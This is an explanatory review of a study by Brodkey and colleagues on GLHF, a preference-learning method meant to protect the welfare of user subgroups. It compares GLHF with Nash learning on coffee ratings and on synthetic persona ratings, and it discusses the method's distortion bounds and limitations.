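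The guarantee improves if a group's members prefer similar responses. Suppose members would get an average utility of 0.90 if each received their own favourite response, and the group's best fixed mix gives them 0.85. With β = 4 and unlimited data, the policy's welfare for the group is at least 0.85 − 1.07 × 0.05, or about 0.80. Distortion is then at most 1.07 instead of 2.07. If all members share a favourite and the KL limit allows the policy to give it every time, the bound approaches 1.

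The value of the guarantee depends on the choice of groups. Brodkey and colleagues prove that if group membership is unrelated to taste, no method can guarantee more than the general limit. In the survey by Zhang and colleagues, country explained little of what people preferred on everyday prompts, so it may be a poor choice of group for those prompts. GLHF's guarantee would still hold for each country, but it would be no stronger than the one Nash learning provides for everybody.

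Good results for every group don't guarantee good results overall. Suppose three equally common types of user all get a utility of 1 from reply 1 and 0 from reply 2, and one group contains types 1 and 2 while another contains types 2 and 3. A policy that gives reply 1 only to type 2 has a distortion of 2 in each group but 3 in the whole population, because both groups' averages include the same well-served users. Adding the whole population as another group solves this problem.

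### Four coffees

The main experiment uses the Great American Coffee Taste Test, in which people rated four coffees from 1 to 5. Brodkey and colleagues set aside 375 respondents to help choose the groups and used the other 3,369 for training and testing. The six groups were everyone (3,369), people aged 45 or over (483), women (759), people who rated their own coffee expertise at 4 or lower (815), people with children (767) and people who work from home (1,424).

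Brodkey and colleagues rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1 and used them as utilities. They simulated one comparison for each respondent in the training set, with the higher-rated coffee winning, and did not give the policies the ratings. They then measured welfare on respondents left out of training and repeated this over 100 splits of the data. The table also includes a study with synthetic ratings, and gives the average distortion of whichever group did worst in each run.

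| Policy | Coffee ratings | Synthetic ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, every option equally likely | 1.12 | 1.74 |
| Nash learning | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| GLHF with everyone in one group | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| GLHF with six groups | 1.08 | 1.07 |

On coffee, GLHF leads Nash learning by 0.20 (95% interval 0.15 to 0.25). Under GLHF, the worst-served group gets roughly 93% of the welfare its best mix would provide, compared with 78% under Nash learning. GLHF with a single group does nearly as badly as Nash learning, so the benefit comes from the group memberships and not from other features of the algorithm.

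The untrained policy also beats both trained policies that ignore groups. When training targeted the average, welfare rose for the population as a whole but fell for several subgroups. As Brodkey and colleagues loosened the KL limit, which let training change the policy more, Nash learning did better for the population and worse for women, older people and those with less expertise.

GLHF's gain over the untrained policy for the worst-served group is small, though, at 0.04. When the simulated respondents chose less reliably (β of 0.5 or 1) and the algorithm picked pairs at random, GLHF did slightly worse than the untrained policy. Using groups also helped the population as a whole only a little, with a distortion of 0.992 under GLHF and 1.005 under Nash learning.

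In the table, GLHF chose its own comparisons while Nash learning used random pairs, but this explains little of the difference. When both methods used the same random pairs at β = 4, worst-group distortion was 1.105 for GLHF and 1.267 for Nash learning.

The results are better than the theory guarantees. Respondents in the main test always chose the coffee they rated higher, which means β is infinite, and so is the limit on distortion. The sample is also far too small for the published bound to be informative. For the smallest group, at 95% confidence, the bound on another mix's winning margin (its share of wins minus its share of losses) is about 2.5, but this margin can never exceed 1. Lowering the bound to 0.1 would take over 1.3 million comparisons for a single prompt with four options. Worst-case bounds are often this loose, but a developer couldn't rely on the formal guarantee with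 any ordinary number of comparisons.

### Six answers about the sky

For the synthetic study, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, rated six answers to the question "Why is the sky blue?" Four were correct but differed in style and technical detail, and two were wrong. The model played 16 personas, covering every combination of two options each for age, education, technical background and preferred style. Brodkey and colleagues grouped the 9,984 ratings into 1,664 artificial respondents and used 1,497 of them for the analysis.

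GLHF's lead over Nash learning was larger here, at 0.30. Choosing pairs according to the current policy also helped more than with coffee. After 674 comparisons, GLHF did about as well as with the full training set of about 1,350 random pairs.

However, the way Brodkey and colleagues built the data favours groups. Within each persona, they shuffled the ratings of each answer separately before combining them. The artificial respondents therefore have no consistent personal tastes beyond those of their persona, and the six groups capture every persona attribute except age. Real people vary much more within such groups.

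The coffee groups weren't a neutral test either, because Brodkey and colleagues chose them after exploring the data and picked three of them because their preferences were opposite to those of the population. They describe both studies as exploratory and say that the margins of error don't account for this selection.

Neither study compares GLHF with another method that uses groups. The simplest alternative would run Nash learning separately for each combination of memberships. Five subgroups allow at most 32 combinations, with an average of about 95 training respondents each. That might be enough to choose among four coffees, and the comparison would show whether GLHF's way of sharing data improves on separate learning at this scale.

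The distortion figures also depend on giving the lowest rating a utility of zero. If a group's best mix has a welfare of 0.50 and the policy achieves 0.40, distortion is 1.25. If even the worst-rated coffee has some value, so that every utility is 0.5 higher, the same policy has a distortion of 1.11.

The biggest limitation is that the experiments didn't train a language model. GLHF learned probabilities for four or six fixed options on one prompt. An assistant has to respond to countless prompts, each with an enormous number of possible responses, and GLHF needs more data as that number grows. A practical version would need to replace each specialist's short list of probabilities with a network that generalises across prompts, and the proof doesn't cover the errors such a network would make.
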